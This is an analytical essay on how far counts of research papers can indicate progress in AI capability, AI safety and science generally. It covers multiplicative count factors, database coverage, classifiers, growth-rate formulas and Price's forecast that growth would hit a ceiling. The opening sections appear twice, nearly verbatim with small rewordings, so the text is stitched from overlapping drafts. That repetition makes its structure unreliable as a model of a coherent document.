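# What the growth of research papers can and cannot reveal about progress in AI capability and AI safety

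## What a publication growth curve measures

A publication growth curve plots the number of research papers on a subject over time, either as yearly counts or as a running total. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price pioneered the use of such curves on science as a whole in the 1950s and 1960s. They are easy to make now that online catalogues list hundreds of millions of papers and anyone can search one and chart the results. People often take rapid growth in the number of papers on a subject as a sign that the subject is progressing rapidly.

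*Empirical analysis of recent temporal dynamics of research fields* (2022), a study of chemistry papers from 2014 to 2020, treats the number of papers in a field as a good proxy for the knowledge the field produces, on the grounds that modern scientists publish their findings in peer-reviewed journals, so more findings should mean more papers. It also quotes a 1976 warning from Pinski and Narin that a publication count measures total activity and that "no inferences concerning importance may be drawn" from it.

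*Whose Safety?* (2026) counted papers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, at a set of AI research venues. The number accepted rose 38-fold, from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. But the venues were accepting many more papers of every kind, and safety's share of all accepted papers rose roughly 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. Over the same years, papers on AI ethics nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, but their share stayed between 5% and 7% because the total number of papers grew about as fast. Neither the rise in the number of safety papers nor the rise in their share is evidence that AI systems became any safer.

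### From research to a point on the curve

Several things have to happen before a piece of research adds one to a yearly count. Researchers do the work and write it up. They make the paper public, in a journal, at a conference or as a preprint (a paper that its authors post online without waiting for peer review). The operator of a bibliographic database, meaning a catalogue of papers and their details, adds it to the catalogue. An analyst then applies some rule that picks out the papers on the subject, and counts what comes through. Research can drop out at any of these steps, so the count is a product:

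papers counted = researchers × papers written per researcher × share made public × share indexed × share labelled as the subject

Suppose a subject has 1,000 researchers who each write half a paper a year, for a total of 500 papers. They make 80% of these public, the database holds 75% of the public ones, and the analyst's rule selects 60% of those, so the count is 180. If all five factors rise by 10%, there are 1,100 researchers writing 0.55 papers each, and the shares are 88%, 82.5% and 66%. The count rises by 61% to 290 (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), although the number of researchers grew by only 10%.

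A share cannot pass 100%. If the three shares in the example keep rising by 10% a year, they will all reach that limit within six years. Growth in the count will then fall from 61% a year to 21%, because only the number of researchers and the number of papers each one writes can still grow. Both would be growing as fast as before, but on a chart the subject would appear to be maturing.

A factor distorts the growth rate only if it changes over time. A database that always contains 30% of the papers on a subject gives a curve that is far too low but shows the correct growth rate.

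### How the factors behave in practice

Growth in the number of researchers is hard to separate from growth in the papers each one writes, because people write papers together. If five people write one paper and each lists it, multiplying researchers by listed papers gives five. Fractional counting corrects this by giving each author an equal share of the paper, here one fifth. Total papers then equal exactly the number of authors times their average output. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) used this identity to split the growth in computer science papers into these two parts, relying mainly on arXiv, the website where computer scientists post most of their preprints. Between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, the average author there went from appearing on 1.54 papers a year to 2.36, but the average team grew from 2.64 people to 4.75. Output per author therefore fell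 from 0.58 papers a year to 0.50, and growth in the number of authors accounts for the whole rise in papers. Fanelli and Larivière (2016) had already found something similar across disciplines in *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*. They followed 41,427 researchers through their first fifteen publishing years and found no increase in papers per person after adjusting for co-authors.

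So in computer science the number of papers follows the number of authors fairly closely, but that isn't true in every field. Knödlseder (2026) reports in *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* that the number of astronomy authors grew by 4.3% a year from 1975 to 2025, while the number of papers grew by only 2.0%. Anyone judging the size of the profession from its papers would have badly underestimated its growth. The number of papers can also grow faster than the number of scientists. Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues (2024) found in *The strain on scientific publishing* that 47% more journal articles were published in 2022 than in 2016, with little growth, if any, in the number of working scientists.

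The choice of whom to count as a researcher matters as much. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divided papers at AI conferences by the number of professors in the field. Over a decade, the number of professors nearly doubled and papers per professor also doubled, to more than 4.5 a year. The divisor leaves out students and industry staff, so a professor whose group takes on more students appears more productive, and the result need not contradict Li and colleagues. Counting authors misses researchers who publish nothing in a given year. Knödlseder estimates that this is about 40% of astronomers, so the 59,940 authors in 2025 imply a profession of roughly 100,000. Counting first-time arXiv authors can overstate the number of new researchers, because about three quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper there between 2010 and 2024 had already published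 elsewhere.

Changes in publishing habits can affect a growth curve more than anything else. From 2010 to 2023, the yearly number of computer science papers on arXiv grew 12.3-fold (about 21% a year). In DBLP, a catalogue of the field's formal journal and conference papers, it grew 2.0-fold (about 5.5% a year). Part of the gap comes from authors who already published formally and began posting preprints too. Li and colleagues report that the share of DBLP authors with a linked preprint rose by 25 percentage points.

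A database's coverage is the share of existing papers it contains, which depends on its operator's policy. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) compares four databases. Web of Science is the most selective and reaches back to 1900. Scopus is broader, especially in the social sciences and humanities. Microsoft Academic took whatever the search engine Bing found on publishers' websites, and Dimensions is meant to include as much as possible. These policies also affect the mix of languages. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) cites an estimate that 75% of the contents of OpenAlex, a large free database, are in English, against 95% for Web of Science. If a non-English-speaking country started publishing more in its own language, its paper count would grow faster in OpenAlex than in Web of Science.

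Papers take time to enter a database, and this indexing lag makes the latest years of almost any curve look too small. Li and colleagues ended their main DBLP comparison in 2023 because the data for later years were still incomplete. Database operators also sometimes change how they process records, which can cause a drop that has nothing to do with research, as happened to OpenAlex in 2024.

The last factor is the analyst's choice of classifier, the rule or model that decides whether a paper belongs to a subject. A classifier may be a search phrase, a trained model, or a method that groups papers into research clusters by their citations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in its *OpenAlex Methodological note*, counts a paper as AI if OpenAlex has tagged it "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". The OECD calls its totals conservative because this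 rule excludes papers tagged only "computer vision". *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (Lu, Tang and Zhou, 2023) shows how much the rule can matter. A search of Web of Science for the phrase "artificial intelligence" returned 95,835 papers from 2013 to 2022. A longer list of terms, drawn up by other researchers, returned 662,844, even though that search covered a narrower part of the database.

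Precision and recall describe a classifier's errors. Precision is the share of the selected papers that belong to the subject, and recall is the share of the subject's papers that the classifier selects. If a subject has 1,000 papers and a classifier selects 1,200, of which 900 are right, its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%. The count equals the true number multiplied by recall and divided by precision, here 1,000 × 0.90 / 0.75 = 1,200. Strictly, the "share labelled" in the product is therefore recall divided by precision, which can exceed one if the rule is loose enough. The classifier that Lu and colleagues built reached 92% precision and 97% recall on papers they had labelled by hand. Those rates would inflate a count by about 5%.

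An error of that size is harmless if it stays the same from year to year, but it often varies because vocabulary changes. Authors may give a new name to work they were already doing, and a classifier that searches for that name will count this relabelling as growth even though the work has not changed.

### Growth rates, doubling times and the two standard shapes

A yearly count is the number of papers published in one year, and a cumulative count is the total up to and including that year. A cumulative count cannot fall, so charting it can make a declining subject look healthy. Bornmann and colleagues illustrate the difference with a subject that has 1,000 papers and gains 100 more, for a cumulative count of 1,100. If it then gains only 90 papers the next year and 81 the year after, the cumulative count still rises, to 1,190 and then 1,271.

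The growth rate g is the percentage by which a count rises in a year. When the analyst has only a first and a last value, n years apart, the average rate is

g = (last / first)^(1/n) − 1

and the doubling time, the number of years a quantity needs to double at its current rate, is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. That is growth of 25.9% a year and a doubling time of 3.0 years. One of the five, IJCAI, did not meet in 2014, however, so the starting value covers only four conferences. Had IJCAI met and added, say, 300 papers, the rate would have been about 23%. Rates worked out from two endpoints are sensitive to this kind of accident.

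Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage each year, with no ceiling. Starting from y₀ papers, the number after t years is

y(t) = y₀ × (1 + g)^t

With 100 papers and a rate of 10%, the following years have 110, 121 and 133.

Logistic growth is S-shaped. It looks exponential at first and slows as it nears a ceiling, K:

y(t) = K / (1 + (K/y₀ − 1) × (1 + g)^(−t))

Here g is the rate at which the quantity would grow without a ceiling. In this model, growth at any moment is proportional to both the current quantity and the room left below the ceiling. At half the ceiling, the growth rate is about half of g. The table shows both curves for a start of 100 papers, a rate of 10% and a ceiling of 10,000.

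| Years | Exponential | Logistic, K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 259 | 255 |
| 20 | 673 | 636 |
| 30 | 1,745 | 1,498 |
| 40 | 4,526 | 3,137 |
| 60 | 30,448 | 7,546 |

After ten years the curves differ by less than 2%, well within the error of any database, so the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. It also matters whether the S-curve describes the yearly or the cumulative count. If it describes the cumulative count, the yearly count rises, peaks when the total passes half the ceiling, and then falls towards zero.

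### What people want the curve to show

Readers bring four different questions to the same chart, and the evidence they need differs for each.

A publication growth curve comes closest to measuring attention, which is how much researchers write about a subject compared with everything else. This holds only if the analyst uses the subject's share of all papers instead of raw counts. Relabelling distorts this measure less than it distorts others, because the spread of a name is itself a kind of attention.

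Research effort means the people and resources that go into a field. To estimate effort from paper counts, an analyst has to correct for the other four factors in the product. The correction may be modest for recent computer science, but for astronomy it would roughly double the growth rate.

Capability is what a technology can do, and the evidence for it is a direct measure of performance, such as an AI system's score on a standard test (a benchmark) or the cost per unit of output. None of the five factors in the product measures capability. Even a perfect measure of effort would have to be combined with research productivity, the progress a field makes per unit of effort, to show how fast the technology is improving. If effort doubles while productivity halves, the publication curve rises steeply but the technology improves no faster than before.

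Safety progress means that AI systems have become safer or that people understand their risks better. Growth in papers is weakest as evidence of safety progress, because safety papers would also surge if AI systems were becoming more dangerous and researchers were responding.

*The Use of Multiple Indicators in the Assessment of Basic Research* (Martin, 1996) distinguishes scientific activity (the people and money that go in), scientific production (the results that come out, mostly as papers) and scientific progress (real additions to knowledge). Martin considered paper counts a reasonable measure of production but "at best, only a partial indicator" of progress. Most papers add very little to knowledge and a few add a great deal, but a count gives them equal weight. Martin also rejected the common defence that distortions in the counts average out in large samples. Pressure to publish for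 promotion or grants pushes counts in one direction, so adding more papers does not cancel its effect.

Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, computed an index of knowledge from the structure of citations among 213 million publications. The index rose in nearly a straight line while the number of papers rose exponentially. I would not rely too heavily on this result, since the index is new and comes from the same kind of database as the paper counts.

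## What a publication growth curve measures

A publication growth curve plots the number of research papers on a subject by year, either as yearly counts or as a running total. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price pioneered the use of these curves to study science as a whole in the 1950s and 1960s. They are easy to make now, because anyone can search online catalogues that list hundreds of millions of papers and chart the results. People often take fast growth in the number of papers on a subject as a sign that the subject is progressing fast.

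Some researchers make this inference explicitly. *Empirical analysis of recent temporal dynamics of research fields* (2022), a study of chemistry papers from 2014 to 2020, treats the number of papers in a field as a good proxy for the knowledge the field produces, on the grounds that modern scientists publish their findings in peer-reviewed journals. It also quotes a 1976 warning from Pinski and Narin that a publication count measures total activity and that "no inferences concerning importance may be drawn" from it.

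*Whose Safety?* (2026) counted the papers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, that a set of AI research venues accepted. The number rose 38-fold, from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. But the venues were accepting many more papers of every kind, and safety's share of all accepted papers rose roughly 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. Over the same years, the number of AI ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, but their share stayed between 5% and 7%, so the field grew only about as fast as the venues did. Neither the rise in the number of safety papers nor the rise in their share is evidence that AI systems became safer.

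### From research to a point on the curve

Several things have to happen before a piece of research adds one to a yearly count. Researchers do the work and write it up. They make the paper public, in a journal, at a conference or as a preprint (a paper that its authors post online without waiting for peer review). The operator of a bibliographic database, meaning a catalogue of papers and their details, adds it to the catalogue. An analyst then applies some rule that picks out the papers on the subject, and counts what comes through. Research can drop out at any of these steps, so the count is a product:

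papers counted = researchers × papers written per researcher × share made public × share indexed × share labelled as the subject

Suppose a subject has 1,000 researchers who together write 500 papers a year, or half a paper each. They make 80% of these public, the database holds 75% of the public ones, and the analyst's rule identifies 60% of those, so the count is 180. If all five factors rise by 10%, 1,100 researchers write 0.55 papers each, the shares become 88%, 82.5% and 66%, and the count is about 290. The count grows by 61% (1.1 to the fifth power is about 1.61), although the number of researchers grows by only 10%.

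Three of the factors in the example are shares, which cannot exceed 100%. If they keep rising by 10% a year, all three will reach that limit within six years, and growth in the count will fall in steps from 61% a year to 21%, the contribution of the two factors that can still grow. On a chart, the subject would appear to be maturing, even though researchers would be joining and writing at the same pace as before.

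A factor therefore distorts the growth rate only if it changes over time. A database that always contains 30% of the papers on a subject gives counts that are far too low but the correct growth rate.

### How the factors behave in practice

Co-authorship makes it hard to tell how much of a field's growth in papers comes from having more researchers and how much from each one writing more. If five people write one paper and each lists it, multiplying researchers by papers listed per researcher gives five papers. Fractional counting corrects this by giving each author an equal share of the paper, here one fifth, so that the number of papers exactly equals the number of authors times their average output. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used this identity to split the growth in computer science papers into these two parts, drawing mainly on arXiv, a website where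 researchers post preprints. Between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, the average number of arXiv computer science papers an author appeared on each year rose from 1.54 to 2.36, but the average team grew from 2.64 people to 4.75. Output per author therefore fell from 0.58 papers a year to 0.50, and growth in the number of authors accounts for the whole rise in papers. *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century* (Fanelli and Larivière, 2016) found a similar pattern across disciplines. It followed 41,427 researchers through their first fifteen publishing years, and the increase in papers per person disappeared after adjusting for co-authors.

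So in computer science the number of papers follows the number of authors fairly closely. But in astronomy, *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (Knödlseder, 2026) reports that the number of authors grew by 4.3% a year from 1975 to 2025 and the number of papers by only 2.0% a year, so the paper count badly understates the profession's growth. Paper counts can also overstate growth. *The strain on scientific publishing* (Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues, 2024) found 47% more indexed journal articles in 2022 than in 2016, with little growth, if any, in the number of working scientists.

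The choice of whom to count as a researcher matters as much. *Position* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) divides papers at AI conferences by the number of professors in the field. Over a decade, the number of professors nearly doubled and papers per professor doubled to more than 4.5 a year. This need not contradict Li and colleagues, because the divisor leaves out students and industry staff, so a professor whose group takes on more students appears more productive. Counting authors misses researchers who don't publish every year. Knödlseder estimates that about 40% of astronomers publish nothing in a given year, so the 59,940 authors in 2025 imply a profession of roughly 100,000. Authors who are new to arXiv are also often not new to research. About three quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper there between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere.

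Changes in publishing habits can affect a growth curve more than anything else. From 2010 to 2023, the yearly number of computer science papers on arXiv grew 12.3-fold, or about 21% a year. The yearly number in DBLP, a catalogue of the field's formal journal and conference papers, grew 2.0-fold, or about 5.5% a year. Part of the gap comes from researchers who already published formally and began posting preprints too. Li and colleagues report that the share of DBLP authors with a linked preprint rose by 25 percentage points.

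Coverage is the share of existing papers that a database contains, and it depends on the operator's policy. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) compared four databases. Web of Science is the most selective and reaches back to 1900. Scopus is broader, especially in the social sciences and humanities. Microsoft Academic took whatever the search engine Bing found on publishers' websites, and Dimensions tries to include as much as it can. Such policies also affect the mix of languages in a database. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) cites an estimate that 75% of OpenAlex, a large free database, is in English, compared with 95% of Web of Science. If a country's researchers start publishing more in their own language, their output will grow faster in OpenAlex than in Web of Science.

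Databases also take time to add new papers, and this indexing lag makes the latest years of a curve look too small. Li and colleagues ended their main DBLP comparison in 2023 because records for later years were still incomplete. Database operators also sometimes change how they process data. The *OpenAlex Methodological note* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which charts AI research from OpenAlex data, attributes a drop in 2024 mostly to such changes.

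The last factor is the analyst's choice of classifier, the rule or model that decides whether a paper belongs to a subject. A classifier may be a search phrase, a trained model, or a method that groups papers into research clusters by their citations. The OECD counts a paper as AI if OpenAlex has tagged it "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". It leaves out papers tagged only "computer vision" and calls its totals conservative for that reason. *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (Lu, Tang and Zhou, 2023) illustrates how much the classifier can matter. Its search of Web of Science for the phrase "artificial intelligence" returned 95,835 papers from 2013 to 2022. A longer list of terms from other researchers returned 662,844, even though that search covered a narrower part of the database.

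A classifier's precision is the share of the papers it selects that belong to the subject, and its recall is the share of the subject's papers that it selects. If a subject has 1,000 papers and a classifier selects 1,200, of which 900 are right, its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%. The count equals the true number multiplied by recall and divided by precision, here 1,000 × 0.90 / 0.75 = 1,200. The "share labelled" in the product is therefore recall divided by precision, which can exceed one if the classifier's rule is loose enough. Lu and colleagues' classifier reached 92% precision and 97% recall on papers they had labelled by hand, which would inflate a count by about 5%.

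An error of that size is harmless if it stays the same from year to year, but it often changes because vocabulary does. Authors may start to use a new name for work they were already doing. This relabelling causes a classifier that looks for the new name to register growth even though the work has not changed.

### Growth rates, doubling times and the two standard shapes

A yearly count is the number of papers published in one year, and a cumulative count is the total up to and including that year. Bornmann and colleagues give the example of a subject that has 1,000 papers and gains 100 more in a year, for a cumulative count of 1,100. If it gains only 90 papers the next year and 81 the year after, the cumulative count still rises to 1,190 and then 1,271. A cumulative count cannot fall, so a chart of it can hide a decline in yearly output.

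The growth rate g is the percentage by which a count rises in a year. When the analyst has only a first and a last value, n years apart, the average rate is

g = (last / first)^(1/n) − 1

and the doubling time, the number of years a quantity needs to double at its current rate, is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. That is growth of 25.9% a year and a doubling time of 3.0 years. One of the five, IJCAI, did not meet in 2014, however, so the starting value covers only four conferences. Had IJCAI met and added, say, 300 papers, the rate would have been about 23%. Rates worked out from two endpoints are sensitive to this kind of accident.

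Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage each year, with no ceiling. Starting from y₀ papers, the number after t years is

y(t) = y₀ × (1 + g)^t

With 100 papers and a rate of 10%, the following years have 110, 121 and 133.

Logistic growth is S-shaped. It looks exponential at first and slows as it nears a ceiling, K:

y(t) = K / (1 + (K/y₀ − 1) × (1 + g)^(−t))

Here g is the rate at which the quantity would grow without a ceiling. Growth is proportional both to the current quantity and to how far it is below the ceiling. The table shows both curves, starting from 100 papers, with a rate of 10% and a ceiling of 10,000.

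| Years | Exponential | Logistic, K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 259 | 255 |
| 20 | 673 | 636 |
| 30 | 1,745 | 1,498 |
| 40 | 4,526 | 3,137 |
| 60 | 30,448 | 7,546 |

After ten years the curves differ by less than 2%, so early data are little help in estimating the ceiling. It also matters whether the yearly or the cumulative count follows the S-curve. If the cumulative count does, the yearly count rises, peaks when the total passes half the ceiling, and then falls towards zero.

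### What people want the curve to show

Readers bring four different questions to the same chart, about attention, research effort, capability and safety progress.

A publication growth curve comes closest to measuring attention, meaning how much researchers write about a subject compared with everything else, provided the analyst uses the subject's share of all papers and not raw counts. Relabelling existing work with a new name distorts this measure less than it distorts others, since the spread of a name is itself a kind of attention.

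Research effort means the people and resources that go into a field. To estimate it from paper counts, an analyst has to correct for the other four factors in the product. The correction may be modest for recent computer science, but for astronomy it would roughly double the growth rate.

Capability is what AI systems, or any other technology, can do. The evidence for it is a performance measure, a direct measurement such as a score on a standard test (a benchmark) or the cost per unit of output. None of the five factors in the product measures capability. To show progress, even a perfect measure of effort would have to be combined with research productivity, the progress a field makes per unit of effort. If effort doubles while productivity halves, the publication curve rises but the technology improves no faster than before.

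Growth in the number of papers is probably weakest as evidence of safety progress, meaning that AI systems have become safer or that people understand their risks better. We would also expect a surge of safety papers if the systems were becoming more dangerous and researchers were responding.

*The Use of Multiple Indicators in the Assessment of Basic Research* (Martin, 1996) separates scientific activity (the people and money that go in), scientific production (the results that come out, mostly as papers) and scientific progress (real additions to knowledge). Martin considered paper counts a reasonable measure of production but "at best, only a partial indicator" of progress. Most papers add very little and a few add a great deal, but a count gives them equal weight. Martin also rejected the assumption that distortions cancel out in large samples. Pressure to publish for promotion or grants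 can skew counts across a whole field in the same direction, and adding more papers does not correct this.

In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) computed an index of knowledge from the structure of citations among 213 million publications. The index rose in nearly a straight line while the number of papers rose exponentially. The index is new, and it has some of the same faults as the paper counts because both come from the same database. As a check that doesn't use citations, they also looked at 61 mathematical conjectures proved after 1960 and found no significant trend in the time from statement to proof. That fits steady progress better than explosive progress, though the sample is small and comes from one discipline.

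Inferring progress from a paper count requires that kind of outside check. Each of the nine cases that follow, from all of science since the 1600s to AI safety in 2026, compares a paper count with another kind of evidence, such as benchmark scores, prices or the dates of later breakthroughs.

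## All of science since the 1600s: exponential or S-shaped growth

The longest publication growth curve covers all of science, from the first journals in the 1660s to the present. Price concluded from three centuries of growth that science had expanded exponentially and would have to level off. Most later researchers, who have much better data, say that growth never levelled off. But Price's forecast was more specific than these critics allow, and part of it has held up.

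### Price's argument for a ceiling

Price (1951), in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, found that the total number of entries in *Physics Abstracts*, a journal that summarised physics papers, grew exponentially between the world wars, doubling every ten or eleven years. The total number of papers on determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra, doubled every 11.8 years from about 1760 to 1880. It then rose in roughly a straight line, meaning that mathematicians published about the same number each year. Price suspected that the research front had moved to other topics and the field had stopped attracting new people.

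Ten years later, in the book *Science Since Babylon*, Price plotted the number of scientific journals ever founded. The number had grown tenfold every 50 years since about 1700, doubling every 15 years.

Growth like that cannot continue for ever. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Price estimated when it would have to stop, in a passage that Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros (2026) quote in *Growth of global science*. Scientists and engineers then made up a couple of per cent of the American labour force, and research took about the same share of national income. Science had already grown 100,000-fold, but another hundredfold increase would require more scientists than there are people. Price concluded that "scientific doomsday" was "less than a century distant".

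A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or 66 years if science doubles every 10 years and 100 years if it doubles every 15. Growth would therefore reach the absurd point between about 2030 and 2063, and would have to slow well before then. The argument does not depend on an exact ceiling, because if the true ceiling were twice Price's, growth would reach it only one doubling time later.

Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, dated the start of the slowdown to around 1950 in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries, and predicted that a "virtual breakdown" of normal growth would follow 30 to 45 years later, between 1980 and 1995. That interval is three doubling times, and Price pointed out that it does not depend on where the ceiling is. On a logistic curve, the time needed to get from one fraction of the ceiling to another depends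 only on the growth rate. For example, three doubling times take the curve from 10% of its ceiling to 47%. Price also expected developing countries to keep world science growing at its usual rate while the leading countries stagnated.

### Four databases and four periods

Unlike Price, Bornmann and colleagues had a database that reached back to the seventeenth century, Dimensions. They combined it with three shorter series, filling the missing early years with statistical estimates, and analysed cumulative counts up to 2018. A single exponential curve fitted to all the data grows by 4.10% a year and doubles every 17.3 years.

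A single growth rate fits three and a half centuries of data badly, so Bornmann and colleagues also used segmented regression. On a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Segmented regression fits several straight lines joined end to end, and estimates both their slopes and the years in which they join. Extra segments always bring the lines closer to the data, so the researchers compared models by the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalizes each added parameter and is lower for better models. The score fell from 2,019 with one segment to 67 with two, −360 with three and −550 with four.

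| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1670s to 1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years | Early modern physics, before industrialisation |
| 1809 to 1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years | Industrial Revolution |
| 1881 to 1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years | Two depressions and two world wars |
| 1952 to 2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years | Post-war period |

Bornmann and colleagues say the best model has five segments, but they list only four. The fifth covers the Second World War, and adding it improves the model's score for all publications by only 0.04.

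The explanations are plausible, but the researchers matched them to the periods afterwards and say that they did not test them. They also suggest that research continued during the wartime slowdown but governments kept it secret. In that case the share of research made public fell, but research itself may not have. Some of the segments in narrower fields are hard to believe. For the physical and technical sciences, the model estimates growth of about 23% a year from 1793 to 1809, which Bornmann and colleagues cannot explain. Their supplementary tables also give a rate of about −3% a year for 1936 to 1943. A running total cannot fall, and the margin of error on that rate includes zero, so the sensible reading is that growth nearly stopped.

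They tested Price's ceiling by fitting one logistic curve to the whole period. The logistic curve scored worse than a single exponential for all publications (2,206 against 2,019, where lower is better) and for the life sciences, but slightly better for the physical and technical sciences (3,331 against 3,346). They rejected logistic growth based on these results.

This is weak evidence against a ceiling. A logistic curve with a very distant ceiling is practically an exponential curve, so it should never fit much worse. The 187-point gap probably comes from how they set up the model. Both scores are also far from the four-segment model's −550, so the comparison was between two poor fits. They also did not try a logistic curve on the years after 1952 alone, when Price expected growth to slow.

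### Where the figure of 8 to 9% comes from

Many writers quote a much faster rate, 8 to 9% a year, from a 2015 study by Bornmann and Mutz. That rate comes from counting cited references by the year the cited work appeared, not from counting papers. The study's count of papers, 38.5 million in Web of Science from 1980 to 2012, grew by 2.96% a year. To reach back to 1650, Bornmann and Mutz sorted the 756 million references in those papers by the year the cited work appeared. The number of references per year of publication grew by 0.45% a year until 1753, by 2.35% until 1926 and by 8.13% from then until about 2000. When they used only the references in papers from 2012, the last rate was 9.20% and the fast period began in 1942.

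Counting references overstates the growth of science because researchers mostly cite recent work. Suppose the number of papers grows by 5% a year, and a paper's chance of being cited drops by about 3% with each year of age. Papers from one year will then receive about 8% more references than papers from the year before (1.05 × 1.03 ≈ 1.08). Bornmann and Mutz wrote that ageing probably inflates the rate. Tijssen and colleagues omit this caveat when they cite the 2015 study for growth in output of 8 to 9% since the 1980s, although the study found growth of about 3% for papers in those years.

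The estimated growth rate rose from 2.96% in the 2015 study to 4.10% in the study five years later. Bornmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the longer period in the newer study. That cannot be the whole explanation, because their segment for 1952 to 2018 includes all the older study's years, 1980 to 2012, and has a rate of 5.08%. The newer study also used broader databases, and it used cumulative rather than yearly counts of papers.

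Cumulative counts respond slowly to changes in yearly output. If a running total has been growing by 5.08% a year and yearly output suddenly stops growing, the total will still grow by 4.8% in the first year and 3.4% in the tenth. A slowdown in recent decades would therefore be much harder to see in the newer study than in the older one.

A database can also show growth because it covers more journals. Bornmann and Mutz cite Michels and Schmoch, who found that the number of articles in Web of Science rose by 34% from 2000 to 2008. Half of that rise came from the operator's decision to cover more journals. Without that decision, growth would have been about 2.0% a year instead of 3.7%.

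### How the forecast turned out

Recent estimates put the growth of world science at about 5% a year. Tijssen and colleagues report 5.5% a year in Web of Science from 2000 to 2021. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, counts papers in Scopus after removing journals and conferences without proper peer review. Its *Discovery* (2026) lists 2.19 million papers for 2014 and 3.53 million for 2024, a growth rate of 4.9% a year. Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Is More Science Really Less Science?*, also put yearly output at about 3.5 million papers and describe the growth as still exponential.

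Baker and colleagues call Price's forecast "strikingly false", and Tijssen and colleagues agree that it has proved wrong. Baker and colleagues attribute the error to the spread of higher education. Price had treated the supply of scientists as close to its limit, but universities opened or expanded all over the world, nearly all of them came to expect research from their staff, and teaching budgets helped to pay for it. Tijssen and colleagues add the rise of China, whose share of the papers in Web of Science went from under 3% in 2000 to 18% in 2021. They also cite Kang and colleagues as evidence that publication output has grown in a straight line, but in that study the knowledge index, not the number of papers, grew in a straight line.

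The NCSES figures for individual countries fit Price's predictions better. In 1965, he expected the leading countries to stall and developing countries to keep the world total growing, which is close to what happened between 2014 and 2024. The combined output of the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan rose less than 2%, from about 735,000 papers to 747,000. Output nearly tripled in both China and India, which together supplied about two thirds of the world's growth.

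Price's timing was wrong, at least for some countries. In the segmented model of British papers by Bornmann and colleagues, growth rose from 6.8% a year in the 1950s to 8.7% between 1959 and 1983, when the slowdown Price predicted should have been well under way. The American evidence fits Price better. Goodstein (1994), in *The Big Crunch*, showed that the number of physics doctorates awarded each year in the United States grew tenfold between 1930 and 1970, to about 1,000, and then stayed there. Goodstein concluded that the exponential era of science as a whole had ended around 1970. That was wrong for papers worldwide, because he had generalized from one discipline in one country.

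The paper counts so far don't rule out the 1963 forecast either. It set a limit of less than a century, which runs until 2063.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

If three centuries of data leave room for argument, the first ten years of a new subject leave much more. Take a cumulative count that follows a logistic curve exactly, with a growth constant r of 0.30. (This is the rate at an instant, and it corresponds to about 35% from one year to the next.) The growth rate at any moment is

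r × (1 − share of the ceiling reached)

When the total is at 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is 29.7%. Eight years later, the total has grown tenfold to 10% of the ceiling, but the ceiling has lowered the rate by only 2.7 percentage points, to 27.0%.

The next table sets this curve beside one with a ceiling ten times as high and a slightly lower growth constant, 0.289.

| Year | Total papers, ceiling 10,000 | Total papers, ceiling 100,000 |
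|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 181 | 178 |
| 4 | 324 | 317 |
| 6 | 576 | 564 |
| 8 | 1,002 | 1,002 |
| 20 | 8,030 | 24,500 |
| 30 | 9,880 | 85,400 |

The two totals stay within 2.5% of each other for eight years. An analyst choosing between them on those data would have to judge from differences that small whether the subject is about to flatten or grow another hundredfold.

Real counts are not nearly accurate enough to distinguish exponential from S-shaped growth. In the NCSES series, annual growth in world output ranged from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.8% in 2021, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, even though the counts are in the millions. Growth in a new subject with a few hundred papers will vary more. The direction of change can also depend on the source. Tijssen and colleagues cite a 5% fall in world output in 2023, when NCSES shows a 1.5% rise.

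A running total smooths out much of this noise, which is why Price used one in 1951, but it does not smooth out errors that persist in one direction for years. The extra journals in Web of Science added about 1.7 percentage points to yearly growth for eight years. If additions on that scale began while a subject's growth was slowing by 2.7 points, they would hide more than half of the slowdown. Filtering can instead make growth look slower. According to its *Technical Appendix*, NCSES removed 3% of Scopus papers or fewer before 2010 but 8% in 2014, which lowered measured growth by roughly a point a year in between.

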